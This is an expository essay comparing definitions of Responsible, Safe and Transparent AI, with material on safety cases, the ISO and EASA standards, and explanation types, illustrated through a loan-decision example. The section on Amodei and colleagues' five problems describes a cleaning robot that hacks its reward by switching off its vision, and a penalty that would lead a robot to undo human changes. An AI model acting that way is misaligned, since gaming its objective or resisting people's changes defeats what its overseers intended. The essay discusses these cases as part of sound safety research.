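Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also divide sets of principles into two groups. AI-specific principles cover matters peculiar to AI, such as explainability, fairness and human agency. End-to-end principles cover everything involved in an AI system, so they also include privacy, security and safety. The principles of Telefónica, the Spanish telecoms company where two of them worked, are closer to the first group, while the European Commission's guidelines belong to the second.

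The split is practical, because most companies already have procedures for privacy, security and safety that they can extend to AI. The lender was protecting its customers' bank details long before it had a model. But it probably has no procedure for checking whether the formula, by rewarding years in the current job, disadvantages parents who took time off, so it has to create one.

The boundary between AI-specific and general principles is unclear, though. Telefónica's supposedly AI-specific principles include privacy and security. Fairness isn't specific to AI either, since a loan officer can discriminate without using it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept that old privacy procedures may not be enough for AI, because learned models need huge amounts of data and explanation tools can create new ways to expose it.

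The split also affects Safe AI, because Responsible AI then treats safety as a general concern about connected IT systems, for which the company presumably already has a process. This is reasonable for a lender but less reassuring for a carmaker whose safety procedures were written before its cars contained learned models.

### Later definitions

Other researchers kept the general idea but arranged the items differently. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024) looked for an agreed definition by searching four databases for papers from 2020 and 2021, and narrowed 10,313 results to 254. Only five of these explicitly set out what makes AI responsible. All five named fairness, accountability and transparency, and four named privacy. Two named explainability, and both listed transparency as a separate item.

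Göllner and colleagues nevertheless merged transparency into explainability, because so many papers use the words as synonyms. In the resulting scheme, explainability and privacy are main headings, and fairness and accountability are subheadings under ethics. They define Responsible AI as human-centred AI that earns trust by making decisions ethically, explains those decisions to users and protects privacy through a secure implementation.

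Their search method probably influenced this result. Every paper had to match a search for privacy combined with ethics, explanation or trust, and the search had no terms for fairness or safety. They also excluded papers about robotics and autonomous driving, where safety is a central concern. The search, more than the field, may explain why privacy is prominent in their definition and safety has no separate place.

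In *Responsible AI*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead kept almost every principle. Their list of 13 counts explainability, transparency and intelligibility separately, and does the same for fairness, "unbias" and non-discrimination. They collected 17,799 research articles that touched on such principles, but only 380 explicitly used the term "responsible AI", so most of the work that these schemes would call Responsible AI goes by other names.

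Javier Del Ser and Francisco Herrera, who co-wrote the survey with Barredo Arrieta, later helped write a quite different definition. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) defines a responsible AI system as one that ensures auditability and accountability throughout its design, development and use, according to its specifications and the rules of its field. Auditability means that someone can check the system against those requirements. Accountability means establishing who is liable for the decisions that follow from its output. The paper treats explainability, robustness and fairness as technical requirements of a separate concept, trustworthy AI.

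The lender would apply this definition in stages. It would first specify the conditions the model should work in, such as lending to salaried people in one country. Auditors would then check the model against the law and the specification, and a model that passed could receive a certificate. The lender would keep monitoring the model after launch. If a self-employed musician applied and the training data contained nobody similar, the system should warn the loan officer or decline to make a prediction.

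Explanations are one of several kinds of evidence that help auditors in this scheme. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues say that auditability *may* require explainability or traceability, and that an audit need not cover every requirement of trustworthy AI. A lender could therefore pass an audit with few explanations if its specification and the law required few.

*A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling* (2026) repeats this definition almost word for word but adds a list of five principles that includes accountability, fairness and privacy, so the newer definition has not replaced the lists. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) distinguishes responsible from trustworthy AI differently. In that paper, Responsible AI has mostly meant good processes inside a company, while trustworthy AI requires results that outsiders can verify. A lender with a diligent fairness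 committee and an unfair model could count as responsible in that sense, though Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues would also want to see an audit.

### Explainability as the foundation

All of these schemes treat explainability as one item among others. In *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, Baker and Xiang (2023) compared 18 frameworks from universities, governments and companies, and identified six pillars of Responsible AI. Fairness and privacy appeared in all 18 frameworks, transparency and accountability in 17, safety in 16 and robustness in 14. They argue that explainability is the foundation of all six, and that Responsible AI could not exist without it.

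The evidence offered for this view is a collection of studies in which explanation methods helped with each pillar of Responsible AI. In one of them, researchers used LIME on models that predicted whether young offenders would reoffend, and found that the models relied largely on fixed characteristics such as sex and nationality. The explanation was useful here, but the study does not show that it was necessary for finding the problem. The researchers also measured the bias directly, by comparing how often the models wrongly labelled people in different groups.

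The case for privacy is weaker still. Baker and Xiang cite work that combines explanation methods with data-protection techniques so that a system can meet both requirements. This shows that explanation is compatible with privacy, but not that it is the foundation of privacy.

Work from 2026 has not settled where explanation belongs. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) groups transparency, explainability and interpretability under one heading and gives fairness and privacy their own headings. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) describes an older scheme by the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, based on the principles of accountability, responsibility and transparency. Explanation falls under accountability, which Dignum defines as the need to explain and justify one's decisions. Her scheme has no separate heading for privacy and includes data governance under transparency.

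### The EU and NIST lists

Companies are more likely to follow a list from a public body than one from a survey article. Two of the most influential public lists are in the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019 and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Each list has seven items, and both documents use the word "trustworthy" for AI that meets them.

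| Subject | EU expert group's requirements | NIST's characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Part of "technical robustness and safety" | Separate item: "safe" |
| Accuracy and reliability | Part of "technical robustness and safety" | Separate item: "valid and reliable" |
| Security | Part of "technical robustness and safety" | Separate item: "secure and resilient" |
| Transparency | Separate item, covering traceability, explainability and communication | Shares an item with accountability |
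| Explainability | Part of transparency | Separate item: "explainable and interpretable" |
| Accountability | Separate item | Shares an item with transparency |
| Fairness | "Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Privacy | "Privacy and data governance" | "Privacy enhanced" |
| Human oversight | "Human agency and oversight" | No item of its own |
| Society and environment | "Societal and environmental well-being" | No item of its own |

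Suppose the lender explains each refusal well but never tells applicants that a model made the decision. Under the EU list, it has met one part of the transparency requirement, explainability, but neglected another, communication. Under NIST's list, it has done well on explainability but may have failed on transparency, which is a separate item.

The two lists also place safety differently. The EU group combines it with accuracy, security and fallback plans, while NIST puts safety, accuracy and security under separate items. Neither list makes safety or transparency part of the other.

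The EU list is guidance, while the EU's AI Act sets binding rules for the riskiest systems, including some that score credit. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also count seven requirements in the Act, but they differ from the seven in the list. Fairness is not a separate requirement in the Act, and the risk of discriminatory results comes up under data quality. Researchers still refer to the expert group's list, and *Closing the AI Trust Gap* uses both it and NIST's framework to support its own definition.

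NIST's framework is voluntary and is being replaced. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which is also the title of NIST's web page on its work in this area (*Super intelligence*, 2017, last revised September 2026). The seven characteristics in the table come from version 1.0.

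A new government can change such a list even if nobody has learned anything new about AI. The lists are good evidence of what public bodies want from AI at a given time, but not of how explainability, fairness and safety affect one another.

### Part, means and precondition

People often say that explainability comes "under" Responsible AI, and the word can stand for three relations.

- Explainability is a **part** of Responsible AI if an organisation without it fails to be responsible by definition.
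- It is a **means** if it helps to achieve something else, such as an audit, that other methods might also achieve.
- It is a **precondition** if the other thing cannot happen without it.

Suppose the lender uses a black box and explains nothing, but a check finds that its model makes each kind of error equally often for men and women. If explainability is a part of Responsible AI, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hold, the lender is not practising Responsible AI, despite the result. If explainability is a means to auditability, whether the lender is practising Responsible AI depends on whether auditors could do their job with test results and records. If explainability is a precondition of fairness, as Baker and Xiang claim, the lender should not have been able to make its model fair.

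The precondition claim is the easiest to refute, because one counterexample is enough. The lender can compare error rates using its model's outputs and enough repayment records, without knowing how the model works. Baker and Xiang could reply that once the lender finds a bias, it needs an explanation to know what to fix. An explanation might well help, but the lender could also retrain the model on better data and measure again, so explanation is only one means to fairness.

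Claims that one thing is a means to another need to be tested by experiment, and the answer may differ from one pillar to the next. Calling explainability a part of Responsible AI is a decision about how to use the term, so no experiment can show that it is correct.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use two of the relations at once. They treat fairness as one of the nine goals that explanations serve and also as a principle alongside explainability. These roles are compatible, because explainability can be one part of Responsible AI and also a means to another part. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say plainly that good explanations do not mean a lender has dealt with fairness, though a reader who sees fairness among the goals of explanation could easily conclude that they do.

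*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) avoids some of this confusion by labelling the links in its diagram. Trustworthiness is at the top, and explainability and responsibility are two of its four dimensions, side by side. Fairness is "required for" responsibility, and accountability "increases" it. The labels make the scheme easier to dispute; Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, for instance, would presumably object that accountability is essential to responsibility and doesn't just increase it.

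The relation between fairness and explanation can also run in the opposite direction. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) proposes that explanations should themselves be fair. One of its five axioms concerns two similar people, *x* and *x*′, who belong to different protected groups, such as men and women. If *d*(*x*, *x*′) measures how much they differ in other respects and *E* is the explanation that each receives, then

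if *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *δ*, then ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *ε*(*δ*).

People who differ by no more than a small amount *δ* should receive explanations that differ by no more than a limit *ε*, which depends on *δ*. For example, a lender might refuse a man and a woman with nearly identical finances, telling him the reason was two missed payments, which he can avoid in future, and telling her it was the short time in her current job. Both refusals may be correct, but she has received less useful advice. Fairness here is a requirement on explanations, so a diagram that puts fairness and explainability on separate branches cannot show this requirement.

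### Lists and taxonomies

This is one reason to doubt that the schemes are taxonomies. A strict taxonomy gives everything exactly one place, so an animal can't be both a bird and a fish. Zhang and colleagues' 13 principles clearly overlap. Even the number of items can be an accident. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list the EU group's seven requirements as six because they combine transparency with fairness.

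The items can also conflict. An explanation may reveal something about the people in the training data, which forces the lender to choose between explainability and privacy. A single item can conflict with itself too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that some definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible with one another. Because the list requires every item, it gives the lender no basis for deciding what to give up.

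All eight governments and political bodies in Baker and Xiang's comparison support accountability, but they seem to mean different things by it. By Baker and Xiang's reading, the US, China, India, Japan and Australia want to hold people accountable for AI, the EU and the UK focus on holding the AI itself accountable, and Saudi Arabia wants both. These positions would lead to very different complaints procedures.

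*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) is unusually explicit about the origin of its categories, describing the taxonomy as "a residue of practice, not a neutral partition of the risk space". It grew out of audits of more than 50 AI systems in 12 sectors, and its most detailed categories are those that came up repeatedly in the audits.

A list of the parts of Responsible AI can help people who run audits decide what to check and who will check it, even if the parts overlap. A lender, for example, could give privacy to its data protection officer, fairness to a statistician and complaints to a manager. The lender wastes some time if two of them examine the same problem, but an applicant may be harmed if a tidier scheme assigns a problem to nobody.

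OCC (2026), the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's framework for its bank examiners, lists 16 components for judging how banks use "super intelligence", a term it uses for systems including those that handle credit decisions and customer service. The components include governance and accountability, privacy, testing, auditability and transparency. None of the 16 headings includes explainability or fairness. An examiner can work through the list without first deciding whether transparency is a part of accountability or a means to it.

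Putting a name next to each item is only a start. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) harshly criticises much of the writing on Responsible AI and distinguishes principles, which state what people want, from methods, which specify how to achieve it and verify the result. Accountability in particular requires specifying who is responsible, for which decisions and through what mechanism, and no technical score can provide this. Similarly, the European Commission's guidance on conflicts requires somebody to document each trade-off, answer for it and keep reviewing it. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the organisation should not deploy the system in that form.

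Duties are harder to divide when a system does more than predict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that Responsible AI developed around predictions about people, whereas newer systems infer facts that nobody collected and then act on them. Suppose the lender's new AI agent reads an applicant's correspondence, infers that she is pregnant and offers her a smaller loan. The data protection officer finds no record of a pregnancy in the lender's files, the statistician's data has no column for it, and the complaints manager receives no complaint because the applicant does not know what happened.

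## The view that Safe AI is a separate engineering aim

Most lists of Responsible AI principles include safety alongside fairness and privacy. But engineers who design brakes, autopilots and chemical plants worked on safety long before these lists existed, and they have their own methods. Some writers therefore treat Safe AI as a separate aim, closer to safety engineering than to explaining decisions.

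Mohseni and colleagues make this distinction briefly, linking Safe AI to safety-critical applications and Transparent AI to information about decisions. They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) for Safe AI, but that paper covers more than their description suggests.

### The five problems

Amodei and colleagues write about accidents, in which a designer had one task in mind and the system did something harmful instead. They illustrate five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

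- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. It can't ask people about every object, so it has to learn from a few answers.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
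- **Distributional shift:** the robot learned to clean factory floors, and in an office it uses the same harsh chemicals or tries to wash somebody's pet.

Side effects and reward hacking occur because the designer gave the robot the wrong objective. Oversight becomes a problem when people know what they want but find it impractical to check often whether the robot is doing it. The other two problems can cause accidents even if the objective is perfect, because the robot is still learning or has learned from unsuitable data.

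The phrase "safety-critical applications" is too narrow for the paper as a whole, because these problems also arise in other systems. Amodei and colleagues discuss a speech recogniser that was trained on clean recordings and is confidently wrong in a noisy room, and a language model that produces offensive text. A loan model trained without any self-employed applicants has much the same problem as the speech recogniser. Amodei and colleagues expect more harm from systems that control something directly, such as an industrial process, than from systems that only make recommendations.

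The paper better supports the other half of the distinction, that safety and transparency are separate. Amodei and colleagues list transparency as a related topic, along with fairness, privacy and security, and expect these topics to overlap usefully with their own. One overlap is in their discussion of side effects, where they suggest training a robot so that an observer can easily infer its goal from its actions.

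An objective can also be easy to understand but dangerous to follow. One apparent remedy for side effects is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. The penalty could be *d*(*s*ₜ, *s*₀), where *s*₀ is the state of the office at the start, *s*ₜ is its state now, and *d* measures the difference. But a robot that followed this objective would resist every change, including changes that people make. If an employee moved a chair, the robot would have a reason to move it back. A better version compares the office with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box.

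### How safety engineers work

Engineers define safety in terms of risk. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which is identical to the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm means injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, so wrongly refusing someone a loan would not normally count. Some risk always remains, and it is tolerable if people accept it in a given context, considering what current technology can achieve.

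TR 5469 also ranks the ways to reduce risk. Engineers should first try to make the design itself safe, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. The narrower "safety" in Mohseni and colleagues' table concerns users misunderstanding a system, so it belongs almost entirely to the last step. A warning that a car's sensors work poorly in fog is useful, but it would be better to build a car whose sensors work well in fog, or one that slows down when they don't.

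Suppose a carmaker is developing a neural network that detects pedestrians and applies the brakes. Its safety engineers would do roughly the following:

1. **Analyse the hazards.** They list what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The network might miss a child in dark clothing, or brake for a shadow so that the car behind crashes into it.
2. **Set a tolerable failure rate.** They decide how rare each dangerous failure has to be, which also determines how much testing they need.
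3. **Add redundancy.** They might add radar to the camera, or a second network to the first. Identical copies would fail together, so TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data, sensors and hardware.
4. **Limit the operating domain.** They might allow the system to operate only in daylight, on mapped streets and below 60 km/h.
5. **Monitor the system in use.** They collect reports of incidents and check whether the inputs still resemble the training data. A network that learned from summer pictures may get worse in winter.
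6. **Write a safety case.** They set out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for its stated use.

The safety case connects the other steps. Its main claim might be that the car is acceptably safe on mapped streets in daylight below 60 km/h. This depends on smaller claims, such as that the network misses pedestrians less often than the tolerable rate. The evidence for that might be test results and an argument that the tests covered every situation in the hazard analysis. An assessor who doubts the conclusion can look for the weakest part of the case, perhaps a test set with too few children.

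A safety case therefore makes transparent the reasons for believing that the car is safe. This differs from Transparent AI, because the case might contain nothing about how the network reached any particular decision.

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) that learned models make several of these steps harder, because data mostly determine what the models do. In conventional software, engineers can usually add a safeguard for each hazard and test it separately. If they retrain a neural network with added pictures of children in dark clothing, it might get worse at detecting cyclists. TR 5469 warns that new training data for one hazard can weaken the protection against others.

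### Why testing alone falls short

For very rare failures, the carmaker can't replace most of this work with testing, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose the system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on *p*, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

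After 1,000 trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. That might be good enough for a system whose failures do little harm, such as a vending machine.

Suppose the tolerable rate is one fatal failure in a billion hours. If each hour counts as a trial, 3 ÷ *n* must be no more than one in a billion, so the engineers need *n* to be about three billion hours without a fatal failure, or roughly 342,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would take 34 years, and if the engineers retrained the network during that time, they would, strictly speaking, have to start again.

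Redundancy can reduce the testing needed to show that a system is safe. If two separate detection systems each fail in one hour out of 100,000, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Showing that one system meets its target takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 cars could cover in about four months.

The weak point is the assumption that the two networks fail independently. If they learned from the same pictures, they may well miss the same child, and the combined failure rate could then be close to that of a single network. The engineers can't rule out a shared weakness from the separate failure counts, so they need other evidence.

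The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Millions of hours on dry motorways are poor evidence of safety on snowy city streets. Simulation lets engineers repeat dangerous situations thousands of times without hurting anyone, but they still need physical tests to show that the simulator is realistic enough.

### A readable rule that fails and an unreadable controller that works

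Two simple cases show that achieving either Safe AI or Transparent AI does not always achieve the other, which supports treating them as separate aims.

The first is a car with a handwritten braking rule, in which *v* is the speed in metres per second and the distance is in metres:

IF the distance to an obstacle is less than 0.5*v* + *v*²/16, THEN brake.

The first term is the distance the car covers in the half second before the brakes take effect. The second is its braking distance on a dry road, where it can slow down by 8 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, the rule makes the car brake at 10 + 25 = 35 metres, which is just enough.

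On ice, the same car might slow down by only 1 metre per second every second. Its braking distance grows from 25 metres to 200, so it needs 210 metres in total but still starts braking at 35. Anyone can read this rule and predict exactly what the car will do, and after the crash the car could give a faithful explanation of why it braked so late. A careful reader might notice that the rule ignores the road surface, so readability makes the mistake easier to find. But somebody still has to think of ice, which is the purpose of a hazard analysis.

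In the second case, a neural network controls the heater of a chemical tank. It saves a lot of energy, but nobody understands how it arrives at its settings. The contents become dangerous above 90°C, so the engineers put a simple limiter between the network and the heater. The limiter cuts the power at 80°C, regardless of the network's output. The tank then continues to warm by up to 6 degrees, to no more than 86°C.

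The engineers can verify the limiter by checking a sensor, a switch and the physics of the tank. They don't need to understand the network to show that its heater settings can't cause overheating. TR 5469 calls this design a "safety cage" and gives two warnings about it. If the limits are too strict, the network just follows the limiter and serves no purpose. Because many systems respond slowly, intervention has to come while the system can still recover, which is why the cut-off here is 80°C and not 90°C.

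The tank is an easy case because a thermometer can measure the hazard directly. A limiter that stopped a car from hitting pedestrians would have to detect pedestrians, which is the same difficult task the carmaker gave the network. It is disputed whether engineers can make a convincing safety case for such a network without insight into how it works.

Explanations can also matter for safety when a person can intervene. TR 5469 gives the example of an autonomous car that drives slowly because of black ice. The human driver hasn't noticed the ice, doesn't understand why the car is going so slowly, and takes over. A short message about the ice might prevent an accident, so in this situation transparency is a means to safety.

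### What current standards ask for

Standards bodies have mostly treated explainability as one useful tool among many. In 2021, Delseny and colleagues, whose working group included engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, listed it as one of seven main challenges for certifying machine learning. The others included robustness, data quality and verifiability.

TR 5469, which applies across industries, sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and check under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and Class III had no known adequate methods when the report came out. One product can contain technology from several classes. The ordinary software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

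If people could fully explain a learned model's behaviour, engineers could in theory treat it as Class I. But TR 5469 describes enforcing sufficient explanation for every Class II system as currently impractical. It recommends considering transparency and explainability in the overall evaluation. It mentions that heat maps, which show what parts of a network contributed to a decision, can help with checking and auditing, but warns against relying on them too much. An explanation drawn from the middle layers of a network is not enough to justify safe behaviour, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate it.

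The report offers guidance but sets no binding requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out. A multi-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is still in development. The comment period for the draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. The proposed scope of Part 2 includes using conventional safety functions to keep an AI system safe, as the limiter does for the tank.

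For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers danger from malfunctions, such as a camera that stops working, and from insufficiencies, where everything works as designed but the design is not good enough, as when a network fails to recognise a person in a wheelchair.

ISO sets out principles for building an assurance argument, essentially a safety case, for each project that uses AI in vehicles. According to ISO, the aim is a convincing claim that there is no unreasonable risk. ISO decided that it could not give detailed requirements for all uses because they vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. The carmaker also has to keep re-evaluating its argument after the cars are on the road. Older vehicle standards still cover hazard analysis.

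Techniques for explaining models play a small part in this scheme. ISO's August 2024 draft has headings for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network, and for interpretable features inside a model. Both headings are in an annex, next to methods such as adding more varied training data. The annex is only guidance, so a carmaker may use these techniques as evidence but does not have to.

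Aviation regulators put more emphasis on explanation. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, makes transparency and explainability one of four themes in its framework for trustworthy AI, alongside assurance, human oversight and ethics. EASA says users, organisations and authorities should get the information they need to understand a system's function, limits and outputs, and that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context.

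This is probably because so much AI in aviation is meant to work with people. EASA's levels run from systems that only gather and analyse information, through assistance and cooperation, to advanced automation with little or no human intervention. A pilot has to decide quickly whether to follow a recommendation, while an engineer or accident investigator has more time and needs more detail. One EASA guidance document places explainability during development and after operations under AI assurance, and has a separate chapter for human factors.

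Much of this is not yet binding. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reported that a second proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation. EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, still lists its machine-learning standard ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

### How "AI safety" came to cover general-purpose models

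While engineers adapted their standards, other researchers used "AI safety" for a much wider set of concerns. Amodei and colleagues had tried to keep the topic practical. They argued that imagining superintelligent machines often led to speculation and was not needed to discuss accidents productively.

Five years later, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) described AI safety as a field concerned with the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. It still listed the same five problems. A robot that breaks a vase can illustrate both a badly designed cleaning product and a far more powerful future system, which may help explain why the term "AI safety" moved so easily from one to the other.

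*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) is about assistants that people could use for many tasks. According to the paper, some methods from software safety engineering apply to AI but are not enough by themselves. It also cites a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues that extends safety to monitoring and to effects on wider systems, including cybersecurity threats that AI makes worse.

Official documents from 2026 show that NIST and the US bank regulator OCC have adopted the term "super intelligence". The term was once used in debates about machines far beyond human ability, but it can now apply to the software behind a loan refusal. EASA planned to discuss large language models with authorities and industry at an event in September 2026, so general-purpose technology has also reached aviation, one of the most cautious engineering fields.

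The engineers' method is difficult to apply to general-purpose models because it starts from a stated use. EASA suggests that regulators ask what a system is for, where its operating domain ends and what it should not be used for. A carmaker can answer these questions about automatic brakes. A chatbot's developer finds this harder, since people use the same model to write software, do homework and ask about chest pain. The developer can't list every hazard, and even the unit for a tolerable failure rate is unclear. One failure in a million conversations might be fine for spelling mistakes but not for instructions that lead someone to take a fatal dose of medicine.

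Parts of the method still work if a company restricts how the system is used. A bank could let a general-purpose agent prepare payments but block any payment above €100 until an employee approves it. This limit does the same job as the cut-off on the chemical tank, and the bank can verify it without understanding the model. A similar limit on bad financial advice would be much harder to build, because no simple measurement separates bad advice from good.

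## The view that Transparent AI inherits the goals of intelligible systems

A limiter can make a model safer without anyone understanding the model, but it does nothing for a person who wants to know why the model refused her a loan. The builders of expert systems set goals with such people in mind. Mohseni and colleagues hold that those goals still apply to modern AI, and their argument has three steps:

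1. Researchers have already established properties and goals for intelligible systems, which users can understand and predict.
2. Transparent AI systems are the intelligible systems that use AI.
3. So the older properties and goals are "ideally transferable" to Transparent AI.

Reasoning from a class to its members works well for goals but badly for methods. Any bridge should stay up in a storm, so a suspension bridge should too, but knowing how to build a stone arch doesn't teach a mason how to hang a road from steel cables. Users of the expert system MYCIN could ask how it had reached a conclusion, and the system would print the rules it had used. A refused applicant may reasonably want to know how a neural network reached its decision, but the network has no such rules to print.

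The word "ideally" suggests that Mohseni and colleagues are making only a modest claim about what developers should aim for. This claim is easy to accept, and it leaves open whether anyone can achieve those aims with a complex model.

The second step is weaker, because by their own definitions a system can be transparent without being intelligible. The argument could work if a system counted as transparent only when its users can use the information. Transparent AI would then inherit the goals by definition, but the dispute would shift to which learned models count as transparent.

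MYCIN was also AI, and EU law still counts expert systems like it as AI. An amendment to the AI Act, published in the official database EUR-Lex in July 2026, gives expert systems their own code in a list of AI types. The older goals already apply to these systems. The difficulty arises with learned models. Mohseni and colleagues caution that complex machine learning raises problems, such as ensuring fairness, that were not necessarily problems in rule-based systems.

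If the lender's staff had written a rule against lending to women, anyone could have read it. A learned model can discriminate without such a rule, for example by finding that certain postcodes predict missed payments when those postcodes also separate ethnic groups. Handwritten rules can also discriminate indirectly, so "not necessarily" is the right hedge. But to find the problem in a black box, people may have to audit it by feeding in invented applicants and comparing the results. Mohseni and colleagues consider such audits valuable but too slow to cover large numbers of algorithms.

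### What the older goals become

Understanding MYCIN meant knowing its rules, or at least being able to look up the relevant ones. Nobody can know a large neural network in that way, so the goal is reduced to a good mental model, a person's working picture of how the system behaves. A mental model can be useful even if some of its details are wrong. Mohseni and colleagues describe an experiment with a music recommender in which people's understanding depended more on how much of the system the explanations covered than on how accurate the explanations were. This result is a problem for anyone who, like Moore and Paris, puts fidelity first.

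The goal of prediction also becomes more modest. An applicant could predict every decision that followed from the lender's two rules. With a black box, a more realistic aim is for the loan officer to predict when the model will be wrong. Even this may be hard. Mohseni and colleagues cite a game in which players earned money according to their scores. The players became worse at predicting a model's failures as the data and the model grew more complicated, even though the task was still simple, with only three dimensions.

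The MYCIN group hoped that explanations would lead physicians to accept the program. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, argue that an explanation should increase trust only when the system deserves it. They also count justified mistrust as a success, because people then know which tasks to keep for themselves. Clancey, a co-author, was a member of the MYCIN group, so he helped revise one of his own group's goals.

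Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what people do. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A loan officer who accepts a model's scores for salaried applicants but overrules a bad score for a self-employed musician may be relying on it appropriately. Asking her how much she trusts the model would not show whether she is. In another experiment that Mohseni and colleagues report, people's estimates of a system's accuracy depended on whether its explanations made sense to them, regardless of how accurate it was.

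Safety, in the narrow sense of avoiding misuse by people who misunderstand a system, depends on knowing where the system stops being competent. A learned model will produce a score for any application, even one unlike anything in its training data, and that score looks the same as any other. Mueller and colleagues recommend letting users try a system and watch it fail, so that they learn its limits.

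Some forms of user control carry over to Transparent AI better than others. An expert who found a bad rule in MYCIN could rewrite it, but the lender's data scientist cannot correct an error in a neural network by editing one rule, and may have to retrain the whole model, which could change other decisions. Users can still try different inputs or overrule the output. Bellotti and Edwards's advice that a system should ask for confirmation when it is highly uncertain carries over better, because it depends on the system's confidence and not on how it calculates, although a learned model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

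Justification is harder still. Swartout could restore the reason the digitalis program checked for calcium because its programmer had known the reason and left it out. No one ever had a reason for a weight in a learned model, so there is none to restore. The weight's fit to the repayment records is evidence that it predicts something, but a loan officer can't tell from that fit when to ignore the weight.

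### Different goals for different people

Mohseni and colleagues sort the goals of explainable AI by three groups of users, and do not expect one explanation to serve them all. AI novices use AI products but know little or nothing about machine learning. Data experts are analysts, or specialists in a field such as medicine, who use machine learning in their work but do not know the technical details of the algorithms. AI experts design the algorithms and the methods for explaining them.

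| Group | Goal | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| AI novices | Algorithmic transparency | A loan officer learns roughly how the model scores people |
| AI novices | User trust and reliance | The officer learns which scores to double-check |
| AI novices | Bias mitigation | A customer can check whether the model treats a group unfairly |
| AI novices | Privacy awareness | A customer finds out which personal data the model uses |
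| Data experts | Model visualisation and inspection | A credit analyst studies the loans that the model got wrong |
| Data experts | Model tuning and selection | The analyst compares two models and picks one |
| AI experts | Model interpretability | An engineer studies what patterns the network has learned |
| AI experts | Model debugging | The engineer finds a training fault and fixes it |

The groups overlap, and Mohseni and colleagues say they separated them mainly for convenience. Bias matters to both the engineer and the customer, for instance, but the engineer might study the network's internal values while the customer needs an explanation in plain English. MYCIN's WHY command began as a debugging tool, so the goal in the last row is at least as old as the goal in the first. The rows on bias and privacy, however, have no real counterpart in the goals of the expert-system researchers.

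The refused applicant fits none of the groups well, because it is the loan officer who uses the model. Mohseni and colleagues presumably mean to include her, since they mention loan decisions under bias mitigation for novices. But a list that starts from users can easily miss people who are affected by a system and do not use it.

They also distinguish six kinds of explanation. The applicant who earns 30,000 and asks for 12,000 might receive any of these from a lender that refuses every risk score above 0.50:

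| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| How | Our model gives most weight to missed payments, then to the size of the loan. |
| Why | The size of your loan raised your score to 0.60. |
| Why not | We could not accept you because applicants whom we accept usually borrow less of their income. |
| What if | A loan of 15,000 would have raised your score to 0.80. |
| How to | If you ask for 9,000, your score will fall to 0.40 and we will accept. |
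| What else | Here are three similar applications that we also refused. |

Mohseni and colleagues' names for types of explanation can confuse readers who remember MYCIN. MYCIN's HOW command explained a particular conclusion, which Mohseni and colleagues would call a Why explanation. Its WHY command explained why the program was asking a question. That command would be useless for the lender's model, which receives the whole application at once.

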